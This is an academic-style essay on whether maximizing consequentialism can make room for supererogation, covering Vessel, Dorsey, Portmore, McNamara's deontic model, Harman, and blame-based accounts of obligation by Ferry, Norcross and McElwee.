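Nearly everyone agrees that you have to save a child from drowning in a pond, even if it ruins your clothes. In his best-known argument, Singer argues that giving to famine relief is no different in any way that matters, so it is also a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several differences that might matter: the child is nearby, you can see who you are saving, and nobody else can help. Singer, Kagan and, more recently, Pummer (2023) deny that these weaken the duty. Others think the duty to rescue people in emergencies is separate from the general duty to help and stronger than it.

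Even if the comparison succeeds, it doesn't support a maximizing duty. *Give Till It Hurts?* (2009) reports Singer's own standard, that you must keep giving until giving more would cause you or your dependents as much suffering as it would relieve. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry points out that deriving this standard from the pond case would require changing the case, for example so that you have to lose both legs to save the child, and it is much less clear that you would have to do that. The doctor stands to lose 8 units out of 10, which is more like losing both legs than ruining a set of clothes. Singer's argument might show that many donations considered supererogatory are really duties, but it leaves room for other acts that go beyond duty.

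## Keeping the maximizing rule and changing the definition

A maximizer who finds it too hard to deny that people ever go beyond duty can keep the maximizing rule and change the definition of supererogation. On the working definition, a supererogatory act is morally optional and morally better than some permissible alternative. One proposal keeps "morally optional" and replaces "morally better" with "better for other people". *The Supererogatory, and How to Accommodate It* (Dorsey 2013) defends another proposal, which keeps "morally better" and replaces "morally optional" with "optional all things considered".

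### Better for other people

Harwood (2003) and J. P. Vessel (2010) both define supererogation by what is better for others, according to *Supererogation and Consequentialism*. Vessel accepts that an ordinary tie for first place isn't enough, since neither act is better than the other. But two acts can have the same total while dividing the welfare differently. Suppose the villagers stand to gain 8 instead of 20:

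| Act | Doctor | Villagers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The totals are equal, so the maximizing rule permits both acts and Go is optional. Go is also better for the villagers, so it meets the new definition, which requires only that an act be optional and better for others than a permissible alternative. The proof that maximizing excludes supererogation no longer works, because it assumed that the better act has better consequences overall.

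No part of utilitarianism has to change to get this result. As *Commentaries on 'Supererogation for Utilitarianism'* reports, Vessel argues that even classical hedonistic utilitarianism doesn't make supererogation impossible. (Vessel then discusses some amendments to the theory, including an "egoistically adjusted" version, but those change the rule itself.)

The trouble is that the result depends on the exact numbers:

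| Villagers' gain | Total for Stay | Total for Go | Status of Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 9 | Wrong |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | Optional and better for others |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | Required |

Whenever two acts produce the same total good and one gives more of it to other people, that act must give the agent less by exactly the same amount. So an act that is supererogatory in this sense never does any net good. Urmson's soldier gives up his life to save several people, which makes his act a duty. To go beyond duty, he would have to die for a single comrade whose remaining life would have been exactly as good as his own.

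*Optimific, Right, But Not Obligatory* (2020) reports Terrance McConnell's complaint that utilitarianism forbids some trivial favours as well as inefficient self-sacrifice. It implies that someone who goes to slightly more trouble for a friend than the favour is worth acts wrongly. The new definition helps only with favours that are worth exactly the trouble they cause.

A maximizer could make more room for supererogatory acts by holding that outcomes are incomparable whenever people's interests conflict. Go would then always be optional and better for others. But this permits far too much. The doctor could let a million people die to avoid a scratch, since saving them would be worse for the doctor.

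It is also hard to see in what sense Go is *morally* better in the tied case. Go takes 8 units of welfare from the doctor and gives 8 to the villagers, and utilitarianism treats a unit as equally important whoever receives it. Dorsey raises this objection to all the views that Vessel discusses. Moral considerations justify both acts, so it isn't clear what is morally special about one of them.

One answer is that morality is about other people. Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, analyses it as "essentially and radically other-regarding". But a maximizer who agreed should leave the doctor's welfare out of the total altogether. Go would then score 8 and Stay 0, so Go would be required.

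Zimmerman offers a more general strategy. A maximizing theory can recognize two sets of moral values, one that settles what is required and another that makes acts better without making them required. Two acts can then tie on the first set and differ on the second. The first set could include total welfare, and the second could include benefit to others. However, Zimmerman adds that the reasons the two sets provide must have distinct grounds, and here they don't. The villagers' 8 units are already part of the total, where the doctor's loss cancels them out. The maximizer needs a reason to count the villagers' gain twice and the doctor's loss only once.

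In *Supererogation, Inside and Out*, McNamara equates going beyond the call of duty with doing more morally relevant good than one has to. Go doesn't meet this definition, because by the utilitarian's own measure it does no more good than Stay. McNamara also describes prerogatives to favour oneself, ranking acts both by overall value and by how good they are for the agent. Someone has such a prerogative when they may do what is better for themselves even though another available act is better overall. The tied case doesn't give the doctor this prerogative, because Stay is better for the doctor but no worse overall.

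The maximizer might say instead that Go is more praiseworthy. But acts that are better for others aren't always praiseworthy. In another of McNamara's examples, a Pharisee who makes a policy of doing the bare minimum promises someone 14 pounds of wheat, misremembers the promise, and hands over 15. The recipient is better off, but the Pharisee deserves no praise for the extra pound.

### Going beyond duty for one's own sake

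Defining supererogation as what is better for others also rules out acts that go beyond duty for the agent's own benefit. Kawall (2003), in *Self-Regarding Supererogatory Actions*, argues that there are such acts. In the main example, a fascist state has imprisoned an innocent farmer in hard but not nightmarish conditions. She notices that the bars on her window are loose, and she knows that the guards have orders to kill anyone who tries to escape. Kawall thinks she has no duty to herself to risk escaping, but that trying would be supererogatory. Milder examples include a waiter who takes a second job to pay for university and a runner who does an extra mile.

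Kawall argues that if a given balance of risk and suffering makes it supererogatory to save a friend, it should also make it supererogatory to save oneself. This is a response to the objection that the farmer is only being self-interested. Kawall asks us to imagine that the prisoner is the farmer's friend and that she is deciding whether to rescue him. If the prison is terrible and the rescue is nearly free of risk, she has a duty to try. If the prison is comfortable and they would almost certainly both be killed, trying is foolish. Somewhere in between, a rescue would be supererogatory.

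This argument isn't conclusive, because people may admire the rescue for the fact that one person takes the risk and another gets the benefit. Some people also doubt that there are moral duties to oneself, in which case the farmer has no duty to exceed. But utilitarians can't easily share this doubt, because they count the agent's own welfare as much as anyone else's. If the extra mile does the runner more good than harm and affects nobody else, they must say the runner has a duty to run it. The proposal therefore leaves utilitarians with duties to oneself that nobody can exceed.

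### Better than reason requires

Dorsey's definition doesn't rely on ties. It has two conditions:

- A supererogatory act is rationally permissible, but not rationally required.
- It is especially morally good in comparison with other rationally permissible acts.

"Rationally" here means all things considered. People are subject to many kinds of requirement, including morality, the law, and the rules of their neighbourhood association. When these conflict, we can still ask what someone really ought to do, and a rational requirement is an answer to that question.

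With the original numbers, Go is morally required, but the doctor would lose 8 units out of 10 by going, and perhaps that is reason enough to stay. If so, Stay is morally wrong but rationally permissible. Go is then supererogatory, because it is morally better than Stay and not rationally required. It is still morally required, which Dorsey regards as a feature of the account. If the doctor could instead cure the villagers by pressing a button at home, there would be no sacrifice to weigh against the moral reasons, so pressing it would be rationally required.

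This works only if moral reasons don't always override other reasons. It also requires that if an act is rationally permissible, any morally better act is too. Otherwise the doctor's loss might make it irrational to go. Dorsey prefers to meet both requirements by holding that self-interest can make it reasonable to do less than the morally best thing, but never unreasonable to do the morally best thing.

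The definition fits any moral theory, because it only requires the theory to rank acts as morally better or worse. Whether an act is optional depends on a theory of practical reason. Dorsey concludes that it is a mistake to object to *any* moral theory for leaving no room for supererogation.

Dorsey even thinks that supererogation supports act-consequentialism, since the theory is well known for demanding more than reason does. Portmore, as a moral rationalist, gave up utilitarianism on much the same grounds. Dorsey rejects moral rationalism and so can treat the gap between morality and reason as an explanation of supererogation. This gives the theory little support, though, because any theory with sufficiently unreasonable demands could explain supererogation in the same way.

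The new definition also doesn't help with inefficient sacrifices. If the villagers would gain only 5, a maximizer still has to say that the doctor who goes acts wrongly and does nothing supererogatory.

### The argument from Gus and Stan

Why change the definition in this way? Dorsey argues that the usual one has unacceptable implications about harming people.

Some supererogatory acts would be duties if they cost the agent nothing. The soldier would have to save his comrades if he could do so safely. On the usual definition, then, the cost must be what makes it morally permissible to refuse. But Dorsey argues that the cost can't do this simply by having moral weight of its own. If moral considerations justified refusing, there would be nothing morally special about making the sacrifice. So, at least in part, a non-moral consideration has to make refusing *morally* permissible. Dorsey attributes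 views of this kind to Raz and Portmore, and argues against them as follows:

1. Gus inherits some money. He can buy a car, which would let him see much more of his partner in a distant town, or he can donate the money and save ten people from death. Donating seems supererogatory, so what Gus would lose by donating is enough to justify not saving the ten.
2. It is morally justified to beat someone up in order to save ten people from death. So the moral reason to save ten people is at least as strong as the moral reason not to beat someone up.
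3. Stan can get the same car, with the same benefits, by beating up his neighbour Jerry and taking Jerry's inheritance. If the car can justify acting against the reason to save ten people, it can also justify acting against a reason that is no stronger.

So Stan is morally justified in beating up Jerry, which is absurd. Kagan's objection to Scheffler's multiplier reached a similar conclusion, but a separate prohibition on harming would answer Kagan. Dorsey's argument is harder to answer because it applies whatever the prohibition is based on, as long as saving enough people can outweigh it. Anyone who thinks ten is too few can make it a hundred. Many people would still think Gus's donation was optional, and very few would deny that you may beat up one person to save a hundred.

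Portmore (2015), in *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation*, points out that the argument relies on a kind of transitivity. If the car justifies not saving the ten, and saving the ten justifies the assault, then the car is supposed to justify the assault. Archer's way out, as Portmore reports it, is to deny that a moral reason's power to justify must be proportionate to its power to require. Some invented numbers show how this could work:

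| Reason | Requiring strength | Justifying strength |
|---|---|---|
| To save ten people | 50 | 90 |
| Not to beat up Jerry | 80 | – |
| To get the car | – | 60 |

Gus may buy the car (60 against 50), and someone may beat up Jerry to save ten people (90 against 80), but Stan may not beat up Jerry for the car (60 against 80). Portmore finds it implausible that moral reasons work like this, and prefers to assess an agent's fully specified courses of action first and their parts afterwards. The argument is therefore a serious problem for the usual definition, but its defenders can respond in more than one way without giving the definition up.

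Dorsey's own view has trouble with Stan too. If the car makes it reasonable for Gus to neglect a moral requirement, it seems to make it reasonable for Stan as well. Dorsey tentatively suggests that non-moral reasons of neighbourliness and etiquette count against beating up Jerry, but it is hard to believe that etiquette makes the difference. Dorsey also replies that calling Stan reasonable is at least less bad than calling him morally justified. But if Stan could reasonably beat up Jerry, then leaving Jerry alone is morally better than a rationally permissible alternative, so on Dorsey's view Stan goes beyond the call of duty by not mugging his neighbour. Dorsey notes that requiring supererogatory acts to be beneficent could block this result.

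### Beyond the call of which duty?

Dorsey says that people have a duty to do something only if they are rationally required to do it. The soldier therefore has no duty to jump on the grenade, even if morality requires him to. Archer objects that this isn't what "duty" means in "beyond the call of duty". "You must take your medicine" can express a rational requirement, but "You have a duty to take your medicine" suggests a moral one.

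Dorsey is offering an account of an existing concept, so it matters which concept people have, even though an argument about the word "duty" wouldn't settle which properties acts have. Archer also has an argument that doesn't depend on the word. It starts from Urmson's reasons for denying that the soldier had a duty, which were about demands and blame. If moral requirements are tied to demands and blame, the soldier's act isn't morally required, and the maximizing rule is wrong about it. Dorsey rejects these ties in other work, but Archer argues that without them Urmson's reasons no longer support a category of supererogatory acts, and Dorsey's account of the category is redundant.

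Archer doubts that Dorsey could tie demands and blame to *rational* requirements instead. Someone might be rationally required, all things considered, to eat healthily without anyone else being entitled to demand it or to blame them for eating badly. Even if the suggestion worked, it would show only that moral and rational requirements can differ, and would add nothing to the threefold classification that Urmson attacked.

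The charge of redundancy may go too far, since someone could find it obvious that the soldier did more than he had to without inferring it from facts about blame. But it seems just as obvious that he would have done nothing *morally wrong* by standing still, and a maximizer who adopts Dorsey's definition still can't agree.

Portmore illustrates the difference by supposing that morality requires you to give at least 10% of your surplus income to the poor, while rationality requires only 5%. Giving 6% is morally better than giving 5%, so Dorsey's definition counts it as supererogatory, even though it is less than your moral duty. If morality requires maximizing, this would happen all the time. Someone who could do the most good by giving £100, and could reasonably give £10, would act both supererogatorily and wrongly by giving £50. Portmore doesn't mind how anyone uses a technical term, but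 thinks that ordinary people who talk about going beyond the call of duty mean moral duty.

Grigore (2019), in *Utilitarianism, Consequentialism and Making Room for Supererogation*, argues that when Michael Slote and Samuel Scheffler modify consequentialism to accommodate supererogation, they also change the concept of supererogation. Dorsey's proposal leaves consequentialism alone and changes only the concept. It lets maximizers say that the doctor who stays at home acts wrongly but not unreasonably. This is more sympathetic than a verdict of plain wrongdoing, but it doesn't imply that the doctor was morally free to stay.

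*Supererogation and Consequentialism* reports that in a later book (2016), Dorsey offers critics who insist that this isn't supererogation another name for the category, the "superdupererogatory". It would contain the acts that prompt people to say "hey, you didn't have to do that". Such acts may well exist, but a maximizer who accepts the new name concedes that no act is supererogatory in the original sense.

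## Separating what one ought to do from what one must do

Maximizers often summarize their view by saying that we ought to do the best we can. Many people find this plausible but would never accept that everything short of the best is wrong. One explanation is that "ought" is weaker than "must". If so, the doctor ought to go to the village, because going is best, but doesn't have to.

This proposal keeps the working definition of supererogation. Going is optional, and it is morally better than staying according to the same ranking that determines what the doctor ought to do. The proposal rejects only line 4 of the proof, the claim that no act short of the best is permissible.

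### The evidence from English

In *Must I Do What I Ought?*, McNamara argues that "must" implies "ought" but "ought" doesn't imply "must". Suppose two colleagues drive to work together and usually choose between two highway exits. The passenger remembers that a bridge on the second route is closed, so the first exit is the only acceptable one. Saying "You ought to turn here" would be true but misleading, because it suggests that the first exit is preferable but the second would also do. A driver who then misses the turn can fairly complain that the passenger should have said "You must turn here".

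If "ought" implied "must", "You ought to turn here" would rule out taking the second exit. People who use "ought" would then routinely suggest the opposite of what their words imply. People do this when they are being sarcastic, for example by saying "that's just great" about a disaster, but the speaker in the car is not being sarcastic.

Deadlines also suggest that "ought" and "must" differ in meaning. You can finish something later than you ought to and still meet the deadline, which is the time by which you must finish. People use the two words for different purposes, too. A queen who tells her subjects that they ought to store food for the winter is giving advice, but if she tells them that they must supply her army, she is giving an order.

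The evidence that matters most for ethics concerns "can", which McNamara takes to express permissibility. "May" is more about giving permission, so you would ask a parking attendant "May I park here?" but ask a passer-by "Can I park here?" "You can take the second exit" is equivalent to "It is not the case that you must not take the second exit". The equivalence fails if we replace "must" with "ought". Suppose the bridge is open but slow, and the second exit will still get the colleagues to work on time. The driver can take the second exit, but ought to take the first.

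The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives a simpler example: "Although you can skip the meeting, you ought to attend." This advice is sensible, but it contradicts itself on the usual reading of deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission. That reading expresses obligation as "ought" and defines an act as permissible when it is not the case that one ought not to do it. "You can skip the meeting" then means that it is not the case that you ought to attend. So if "can" expresses permissibility, the word for requirement is "must".

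According to Silk, in *What Normative Terms Mean and Why It Matters for Ethical Theory*, linguists commonly draw a similar distinction between *weak* necessity modals, such as "ought" and "should", and *strong* ones, such as "must" and "have to". It makes sense to say "I should help the poor, but I don't have to", but not "I must help the poor, but it's not as if I should". Silk also quotes Bernard Williams's summary: "Ought is related to must as best is related to only."

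### The objection that "ought" is ambiguous

Someone might reply that "ought" has two meanings, and that in moral contexts it often means the same as "must". For example, "You ought to keep your promise" doesn't sound like a mere recommendation.

McNamara answers that "ought" sounds strong when applied to keeping a promise because keeping a promise is usually something you must do, not because "ought" has a second meaning. He compares the word "or". "Either it's Tuesday or it's Thursday" seems to exclude both because no day is both, so we don't need a special exclusive meaning of "or" to explain it. When the act is less likely to be a duty, as in "You ought to give more to charity" or "You ought to do Bob the favour", the suggestion of a requirement disappears. "Ought" is also weaker than "must" outside ethics. Someone who says that Bob ought to be home by now sounds less sure than someone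 who says that he must be. A single weak meaning of "ought" explains all of these examples.

If Harman (2016) is right, even a promise can be something a person ought to keep but not something they must keep. *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes* describes Cara, who has promised to meet a nervous flier at the airport. Her car breaks down, and getting it repaired in time would cost an extra $100. Harman thinks this cost could release Cara from any requirement to go, but that she could still rightly conclude that she should go because she promised.

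The proposal depends on whether being the best act and being a required act are different properties, not on whether McNamara wins this argument. If "ought" has two meanings, maximizers can say that they are using the weaker one. Philosophers can also use "ought" for requirements, as long as they don't then rely on the plausibility of "we ought to do the best we can" in its weaker sense.

### McNamara's model

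McNamara's model of how these properties could fit together is called "Doing Well Enough". It begins with an agent's alternatives, each of them a complete possible world, although complete courses of action would do as well. Some of the alternatives are acceptable, and there is always at least one of these. The acceptable alternatives are then ranked among themselves from morally worse to morally better, with ties allowed. The status of an act depends on which of them include it:

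| Status | Where the agent does the act |
|---|---|
| MUST | In every acceptable alternative |
| CAN | In at least one acceptable alternative |
| OPTIONAL | In some acceptable alternatives but not others |
| OUGHT | In all the highest-ranked acceptable alternatives |
| MIN (part of doing the minimum) | In all the lowest-ranked acceptable alternatives |
| Beyond the call | In at least one acceptable alternative, but in none of the lowest-ranked |
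| Permissibly suboptimal | In at least one acceptable alternative, but in none of the highest-ranked |

McNamara illustrates these distinctions with a duty to give someone delicate and troubling news. Suppose that the least you can do is send a sensitive email, that phoning is better, that visiting is best, and that you may not do more than one of these. You must pass on the news, since you do that in every acceptable alternative. You ought to visit. Phoning and visiting are both beyond the call, because doing the minimum rules them out. Phoning is also permissibly suboptimal, because you could have visited. An act can therefore go beyond duty and still not be what you ought to do.

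The table assumes that there is a highest and a lowest rank. McNamara's official definitions don't need this assumption:

- OUGHT *p* is true if there is an acceptable alternative *j* such that *p* holds in *j* and in every acceptable alternative ranked at least as high as *j*.
- MIN *p* is true if there is an acceptable alternative *j* such that *p* holds in *j* and in every acceptable alternative ranked no higher than *j*.

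Suppose you could give any amount to charity, without limit, and larger gifts were always better. The maximizing rule would make every gift wrong, but in McNamara's model every gift could be acceptable, even though whatever amount you gave, you ought to have given more.

Now suppose that Stay and Go are both acceptable for the doctor, and that they are ranked by total welfare, which is 10 for Stay and 22 for Go. The doctor may do either, so neither is required. The doctor ought to Go because it ranks highest. Staying is the least the doctor can do, and Go is beyond the call because it is permissible and incompatible with doing the minimum. Go therefore has both marks of a supererogatory act.

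The maximizing rule corresponds to a special case of the model in which the only acceptable alternatives are those that tie for best. The highest-ranked acceptable alternatives are then also the lowest-ranked acceptable ones, so MUST, OUGHT and MIN coincide and no act goes beyond the call of duty. McNamara points out that deontic logicians have often built this special case into their theories by treating an act as obligatory if it happens in all morally ideal worlds. Bengt Hansson, for example, allowed that there may be many such worlds but held that the differences between them "cannot be morally relevant".

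The model also separates being optional from being morally indifferent. An act is indifferent only if, at every level of the ranking, there is an acceptable alternative that includes it and another that doesn't. Wearing black trousers when you deliver the bad news is presumably indifferent, because you could do equally well at each level in trousers of another colour. Visiting isn't indifferent, because you can't reach the top level without it. Optional acts can therefore matter morally, contrary to the threefold classification that Urmson attacked.

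### Problems with the definitions

The definition of "beyond the call" isn't quite right for acts that are not fully specified. A review of McNamara's *Doing well enough* (1996) gives an example with three alternatives. The best is to visit your aunt after telling her you are coming. Not visiting is worse but acceptable, and turning up unannounced is unacceptable. Visiting is permissible, because one of the acceptable alternatives includes it, and doing the minimum rules it out. The definition therefore counts *visiting* as supererogatory, even though visiting unannounced is worse than not visiting. Intuitively, only *announced* visiting is supererogatory.

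The same problem arises if the doctor goes to the village to sell fake medicine. One solution is to apply the definition only to complete descriptions of what the agent does. Going to the village and treating people is then beyond the call of duty, but going to the village as such is not.

The definition also depends on the acceptable alternatives being comparable. McNamara offers a weaker version of the logic that allows two acceptable alternatives to be incomparable. If Stay and Go were the only acceptable alternatives and were incomparable, each would count as a minimum, because nothing would rank below it. Since each would also exclude the other, the definition would imply that both were beyond the call, which can't be right. McNamara's main version avoids this by requiring any two acceptable alternatives to be comparable.

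Inefficient self-sacrifice is a more serious problem for a maximizer. Suppose the villagers would gain only 5, so that Go totals 7 and Stay still totals 10. If both acts are acceptable, the doctor ought to Stay, which is plausible enough. But Go is now the lowest-ranked acceptable alternative, so giving up 8 units of welfare to help the villagers is the *least* the doctor can do, and staying home is beyond the call of duty.

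Maximizers could avoid this result by excluding Go from the acceptable alternatives, but then they would again have to say that the doctor's sacrifice is wrong. They could also rank the alternatives by something other than total welfare, but then what one ought to do would no longer be whatever maximizes the total. The problem comes from combining McNamara's definitions with a utilitarian ranking, which the model doesn't require.

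### Is the best what one ought to do?

McNamara uses the distinction to explain both the appeal of utilitarianism and what is wrong with it. Utilitarians are right that we ought to do the best we can, though they may be wrong about what is best. But they treat "ought" as expressing a requirement and so demand too much. McNamara thinks that many defenders of supererogation make the same mistake, which is why they have found it hard to explain how an act could be both best and optional.

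This explains well why a principle that sounds harmless draws people to utilitarianism, but it works less well as a diagnosis of particular utilitarians. Sidgwick's claim was about what is *wrong*, and Kagan's challenge is about the *permission* to do less than the best. Neither depends on the meaning of "ought", so clearing up a confusion about the word doesn't answer them.

The distinction is more damaging to the argument that puzzled Raz. Raz reasoned that if the balance of reasons favors a supererogatory act, we "conclusively" ought to do it, so failing to do it should be blameworthy. Silk objects that "conclusive ought" is a philosopher's phrase and that the argument depends on how we read it. If it means "must", omitting the act is plausibly blameworthy, but we need an argument that people must always do what they have most reason to do. If it means "should", it is easier to accept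 that people should do what they have most reason to do, but it doesn't follow that they are to blame if they don't.

None of this shows that the weak "ought" picks out what is *best*. Silk suggests a different theory of weak necessity, on which "should" leaves open whether the circumstances that would make an act necessary hold. For example, "I should help Alice move" implies that I would have to help her if nothing more important came up, such as a drowning child on the way to her flat. If a friend says that family is very important, it is natural to reply "You should take care of your mother". Once you both agree that family is more important than anything else, "You must take care of your mother" becomes more natural.

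Silk applies this to people who feel they had to perform a heroic act. Philip Hallie interviewed villagers from Le Chambon, in France, who had protected Jews from the Nazis, and they told him that they had only done what had to be done. Silk suggests that some moral norms apply only to people who meet a further condition, such as having a higher calling. Those who think they meet it will say "I must", while others can say that they should do the act without deciding whether they meet it. The act is supererogatory in the sense that people in general don't have to do it. Having the calling may also be supererogatory.

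This account plausibly explains why heroes talk as they do, but it is less useful to a maximizer. If the doctor's calling requires going to the village, then going isn't optional for that doctor, even if acquiring the calling was both good and optional.

Harman's argument for an "ought" without a "must" relies on cases instead of a theory of what the words mean. In one, Amanda, a philosophy professor, receives a student's third draft at 11 p.m. the night before the paper is due. The student is close to a breakthrough and will lose his scholarship if he fails the class. Amanda is tired, and commenting would take half an hour. She knows she doesn't have to do it, but she keeps deliberating and decides she should. Harman thinks Amanda could be right, and that leaving the draft until morning would then be a *morally permissible moral mistake*, which is something she shouldn't do, for moral reasons,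 but which isn't wrong.

But Harman doesn't think people always ought to do what produces the most good. Brenda and Rose have both worked for years towards the same dream job, and they are the two strongest candidates. Rose has a worse job and a family to support, so she stands to gain more. It would be supererogatory for Brenda to withdraw her application, but Harman thinks that, all things considered, she shouldn't. If the best act is the one that produces the most total welfare, maximizers have to disagree. They could say Brenda *morally* ought to withdraw, even if she has good enough non-moral reasons not to. They could also say she ought to withdraw all things considered, which is less harsh than saying she must, but still hard to believe.

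Someone can also believe in supererogation without believing in a weak "ought". According to *Heroes and Jerks* (2026), many people think that some permissible options are morally better than others, but that it is never true that we should choose one permissible option over another. The chapter argues instead that we sometimes should be heroes even though we don't have to be. A maximizer who adopts the present proposal needs the much stronger claim that the best option is *always* the one we ought to choose.

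### What makes an alternative acceptable?

Suppose the maximizer is right about "ought". The doctor ought to Go because Go has the better consequences. Is Stay wrong?

McNamara's model doesn't settle this. If Stay and Go are both acceptable, Go is beyond the call. If only Go is acceptable, Go is required and Stay is wrong. (McNamara rules out the case where only Stay is acceptable by assuming that the highest-ranked acceptable alternatives are also the morally best.) The application to the doctor made room for supererogation by *supposing* that Stay was acceptable, which Kagan and other maximizers deny. McNamara describes the framework as "fairly neutral" between accounts of what is obligatory and of what makes some options better than others.

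It would be unfair to object that a logic of moral concepts should have told us which acts are wrong. But the proposal was supposed to make room for supererogation within a maximizing theory, and for that we need to know which acts the theory counts as wrong. The ranking used for "ought" doesn't contain enough information to tell us. Compare the original case with one in which the doctor can help the villagers by pressing a button at home:

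| Case | Act | Doctor | Villagers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Stay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Epidemic | Go | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Button | Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Button | Press | 10 | 12 | 22 |

The totals are the same in both cases, so a theory on which one ought to maximize total welfare implies that the doctor ought to Go in the first and Press in the second, by the same margin. But nearly everyone thinks that the doctor *must* press the button and doesn't have to go to the village. A rule based only on the totals has to count Stay and doing nothing as either both wrong or both permissible. So if common sense is right about these cases, whether an alternative is permissible must depend on something besides the totals, such as how much the doctor would have to sacrifice.

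*Beyond Obligation* (Ferry 2015) gives an everyday example of the same gap. A moral perfectionist might donate fifty dollars to UNICEF, while the rest of us are within our rights to spend the money on shoes. We can represent this by counting both options as acceptable and ranking the donation higher. But someone who thinks buying the shoes is wrong can use the same model, leave that option out of the acceptable set, and ask why it should have been included.

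The distinction between weak and strong necessity shows that there can be a coherent moral view on which what is best is separate from what is required, and people are blameworthy only for failing to do what is required. But Silk is explicit that the distinction doesn't settle whether any act is supererogatory. Perhaps people must do whatever is best, but anyone who thinks so needs a moral argument that doesn't depend on confusing the two kinds of necessity. Likewise, a maximizer who thinks that Stay is permissible needs a moral argument for that.

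In *Going above and beyond*, McElwee (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by asking why the morally best act wouldn't be required. He argues that the key to answering this question is a substantive account of requirement, and that similar challenges arise for going beyond what is required in non-moral domains.

Until maximizers provide such an account, their theory of "ought" is compatible with very different views about wrongness. One is the original maximizing rule, on which only the best act is permissible and so nothing is supererogatory. Another is the view that nothing is ever wrong. On that view, the doctor who goes to the village to sell fake medicine has done something inferior but permissible, and there is no duty to go beyond. Maximizers who want something in between could simply add a list of acceptable acts to the theory, but then permissibility would not depend on consequences.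 To remain consequentialists about right and wrong, they have to derive the line between acceptable and unacceptable acts from consequences, perhaps those of blaming people or of having certain moral rules.

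## Fixing obligation by blame or by rules

A maximizer can base the line between permissible and impermissible acts on consequences other than the act's own. Go would still be better than Stay because it has the higher total, so the doctor ought to go. But whether Stay is *wrong* would depend, for example, on whether people should blame doctors who stay or whether the best set of moral rules forbids staying. Such theories are forms of *indirect* consequentialism, whereas the maximizing rule is direct because it judges each act by its own consequences.

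### Duty and accountability

The blame version starts from a remark in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill wrote that when we call an act wrong, we imply that the person who did it ought to be punished by the law, by other people's opinion or, failing those, by "the reproaches of his own conscience". Norcross, in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, thinks Mill was describing how people ordinarily use the word "wrong", not proposing a definition for utilitarians, though the remark does suggest one.

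Ferry builds on it in a 2013 article that *Supererogation and Consequentialism* discusses. According to Ferry, the reasons for and against an act determine how good it is, and we ought to do what we have most reason to do, which means doing our best. Whether an act is a duty depends instead on whether people ought to hold us accountable for doing it. If nobody ought to hold the doctor accountable for staying, Stay is permissible even though the doctor ought to Go. Go therefore has both marks of a supererogatory act, and it is better than Stay by the same ranking the maximizer uses for "ought".

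This could also explain why the doctor must cure the villagers if pressing a button at home would do it, but doesn't have to travel to them. Refusing to help when it requires no sacrifice seems a much better reason to hold someone accountable than refusing to make the trip.

McElwee (2010), in *The rights and wrongs of consequentialism*, had already defended a similar combination. On this view, we have most reason to bring about the best consequences, but we aren't morally obliged to. Our obligations depend on norms about when guilt and blame are *fitting*. Basing obligation on whether these feelings are fitting, rather than on whether to hold someone accountable, makes a big difference to how well the proposal withstands objections.

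### When blaming someone is useful

Suppose an act is wrong if and only if we ought to punish the agent. Norcross objects that this definition is circular or leads to a regress. If "ought" expresses a requirement, then to know whether it was wrong for the doctor to stay, we have to know whether it would be wrong for us not to punish the doctor. That depends on whether it would be wrong for other people not to punish *us*, and so on.

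Anyone who separates "ought" from "must" can reply that "We ought to punish the doctor" can mean that there is most reason to do so. This reading explains wrongness without mentioning it again. But it raises a different problem for consequentialists, who usually think there is most reason to punish someone when punishing them has the best consequences.

In the medical association example, whether censuring the doctor for staying does more good than harm depends on how much more likely it makes the next doctor to go. On this view, whether Stay is wrong depends on that too. Two doctors could stay at home for the same reasons and with the same results, and only one of them would have acted wrongly, because that doctor's successor happened to be easier to influence. Norcross argues that this can't be right, because if one act is wrong, so is any act done in exactly similar circumstances with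 the same intention and consequences.

Norcross also imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could. Punishing her as a scapegoat might still do more good than leaving her alone, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that she had done something wrong.

Perhaps wrongness only creates a presumption in favour of blame, and innocence a presumption against it. Agnes could then be innocent even if, all things considered, we should punish her. But Norcross points out that utilitarians don't recognize any such presumption. If punishing Agnes does even slightly more good, they have to say that punishing her is better and that her innocence doesn't count against it.

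Archer raises a similar problem for Ferry in *Supererogation and Consequentialism*. A passer-by hears someone screaming inside a burning building. Running in would be dangerous, and the passer-by isn't a firefighter, so a rescue seems supererogatory. Suppose an evil demon will destroy a city unless everyone holds the passer-by accountable for attempting the rescue. Everyone then has an overwhelming reason to do so, which on Ferry's view makes the rescue a duty. But the passer-by's own reasons have hardly changed, because the demon cares only about what everyone else does and running into the building won't save the city.

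In Archer's other case, Jane is obligated to pay her taxes until the demon demands that people require her *not* to pay them. Paying them then seems wrong, although she has as much moral reason to pay as before. A consequentialist can readily accept that people should pretend to be angry with Jane to save a city, but it is much harder to accept that she would deserve their anger.

### When blame is fitting

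The obvious reply is that the demon provides the wrong kind of reason for blame. Similarly, if a demon were going to destroy a city unless you believed that the moon is made of cheese, you would have an excellent reason to *want* to believe it, but no evidence that it was true.

In *Right and Wrong*, McElwee (2022) responds to Norcross by distinguishing whether to punish or reproach someone from whether that person is blameworthy. The first question is about what to do, and consequentialists can answer it by looking at the consequences. The second is about whether it would be fitting to *feel* blame towards the person. If shouting at a mafia don would get you killed, you shouldn't do it, but he still deserves your anger.

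McElwee adds that Norcross's own principles support the distinction, because they are just as plausible with "blameworthy" in place of "wrong". If one doctor is blameworthy for staying, so is any other doctor who does the same thing in the same circumstances, and Agnes isn't blameworthy just because punishing her would be useful. So Norcross has shown that wrongness doesn't depend on whether punishment is useful, but neither does blameworthiness, and wrongness may still be connected to blameworthiness.

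This deals with the cases of the demon and Agnes. It also gives the maximizer a better explanation than Sidgwick's of why doctors who stay at home don't seem to deserve even unspoken reproach. If duty depends on which feelings are fitting, these doctors did nothing wrong. The doctor's loss helps determine whether staying at home is wrong in the first place, rather than merely serving as an excuse. McElwee allows that someone's particular circumstances can excuse a wrong act, but he describes a wrong act as one for which a person in *typical* circumstances would merit blame, and any doctor in this position would lose 8 units out of 10.

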